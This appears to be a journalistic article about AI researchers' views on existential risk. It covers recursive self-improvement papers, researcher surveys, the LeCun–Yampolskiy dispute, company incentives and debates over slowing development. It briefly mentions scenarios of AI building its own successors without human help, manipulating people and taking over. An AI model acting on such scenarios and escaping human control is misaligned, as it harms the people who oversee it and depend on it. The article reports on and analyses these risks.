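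The subject had meanwhile entered the technical literature. Hinton and Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a September paper on an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper on the step from human-level to superhuman machines. Shane Legg, who remembered colleagues rolling their eyes at him in 2010, co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. ICML, one of the conferences whose papers had almost never mentioned harm, planned a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one.

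Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, had already estimated in May that AI had at least a 60 per cent chance of building its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He called this a reluctant view. Conitzer tried a small version of this himself when, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after one prompt, then worked on improvements when he asked. The model was poor, and the test does not show that AI can invent anything radically new, but the AAAI panel had no comparable demonstration to discuss in 2009.

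*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers show how much has been written on the subject, but they are not independent evidence about the danger, since the models were probably repeating published polls from their training data.

### Researchers who call it a distraction

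Some people still think the subject draws attention away from more urgent ones, such as lost jobs and misinformation. The best support for this is a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. It asked them an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk.

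The result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because researchers can think extinction has a real chance of happening and still worry more about nearer harms. In that survey, 83 per cent found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI might help to spread false information, and a large minority, 46 per cent, said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Critics who say that one concern displaces the other would need evidence that people who worry about extinction do less about misinformation.

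A related complaint is that a few people dominate the discussion. Tech Brew (2025) quotes survey authors who found a wide range of opinion among AI researchers and said it was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including the heads of AI companies. Critics in earlier decades had the opposite complaint, that the field's leaders would not discuss the future of their work.

Other sceptics engage with the argument and reject it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to split what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into separate premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and then looked for the premises on which pairs of speakers disagreed.

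One such pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent machines is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how quickly machines will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual progress in which defences keep up with attacks. He thinks, for instance, that if a machine tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people would have no chance to try again if a failure caused extinction.

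Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, and a language model did most of the reading. But if Koçak and colleagues are right that the dispute is mainly about forecasts and causes, evidence could in principle settle much of it. Researchers can also discuss the question without becoming alarmed. LeCun, for example, has considered what would follow from building human-level machines and concluded that people could cope.

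### Share sales, rivals and publicity

Researchers at AI companies now have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their technology might do. Conitzer notes that some of these companies are likely to sell shares to the public soon at extremely high valuations, so their claims about powerful technology may be hype. People often dismiss the companies' warnings as hype too. Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do, but a warning about next year's machine can also make this year's look more impressive. He also believes that many of the employees who speak out are sincere.

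Coxon accuses company executives of the opposite fault. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says they choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, while he hears the same people express fear in private. The claim rests on his word, but if it is true, even leaders who openly discuss extinction are holding something back, as the reputation explanation would predict. He also says many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake, which would be inattention rather than concealment.

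Interviews with employees have similar limits. Palisade Research, a non-profit that agrees broadly with Coxon, published conversations with twelve current and former staff of the largest laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also campaigns on this subject, so it benefits from striking interviews.

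After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its most advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such a sacrifice is usually better evidence of fear than a statement, since a company interested only in publicity could have issued a warning and kept working. But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after a public failure, so the pause does not prove that its leaders were afraid.

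Competition affects what people do more directly than what they say. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) estimated the cash value of AGI at a minimum of about 15 quadrillion dollars and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as AI research gets closer to it. He complained that companies said they could not guarantee the safety of their systems and that China would take over the world if governments insisted on guarantees. He thought the companies had created this problem themselves by choosing a technology they did not understand. By 2026 the US Treasury was also using the argument about China, saying that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

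Many people describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Whether the description fits depends on what a company expects of its own machine. A company that expects to control its machine will be tempted to build it even if all its rivals hold back. But a company that thinks its own machine would be as deadly as anyone else's gains nothing by being first, and a credible promise from its rivals not to build might be enough to make it stop. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate the difficulty of coordinating, and says they could simply stop by themselves.

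### No agreement on what to do

Researchers who now discuss the danger still disagree about the remedy. In the survey of December 2024, 34 per cent were most optimistic about a faster pace of development over the next five years, 34 per cent about a slower one and 29 per cent about the current one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The events of the summer may have changed researchers' minds, but differences in the samples and questions could also explain the gap.

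Agreement on specific proposals is no closer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. But in the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the danger of training a stronger system depends on how far it goes beyond earlier ones, not on how quickly developers build it. A slower schedule spreads the same steps over more months, so its benefit depends on what safety researchers achieve in the extra time.

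In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event that tried to list the conditions under which people should allow recursive self-improvement. One person left because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The rest entered their conditions in a spreadsheet. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, others wanted a deep understanding of how to make advanced AI good for humanity, and someone asked for assurance that the machine would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

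Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI that would stay mostly inside computers. Others imagined machines that run factories and act in the physical world for reasons people can still follow, or machines whose thinking people cannot follow at all. He says asking people to guide that last kind of machine would be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. He does not know who has thought carefully about which of these would happen. When asked, some of his colleagues say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, and then seem to go on living as before.
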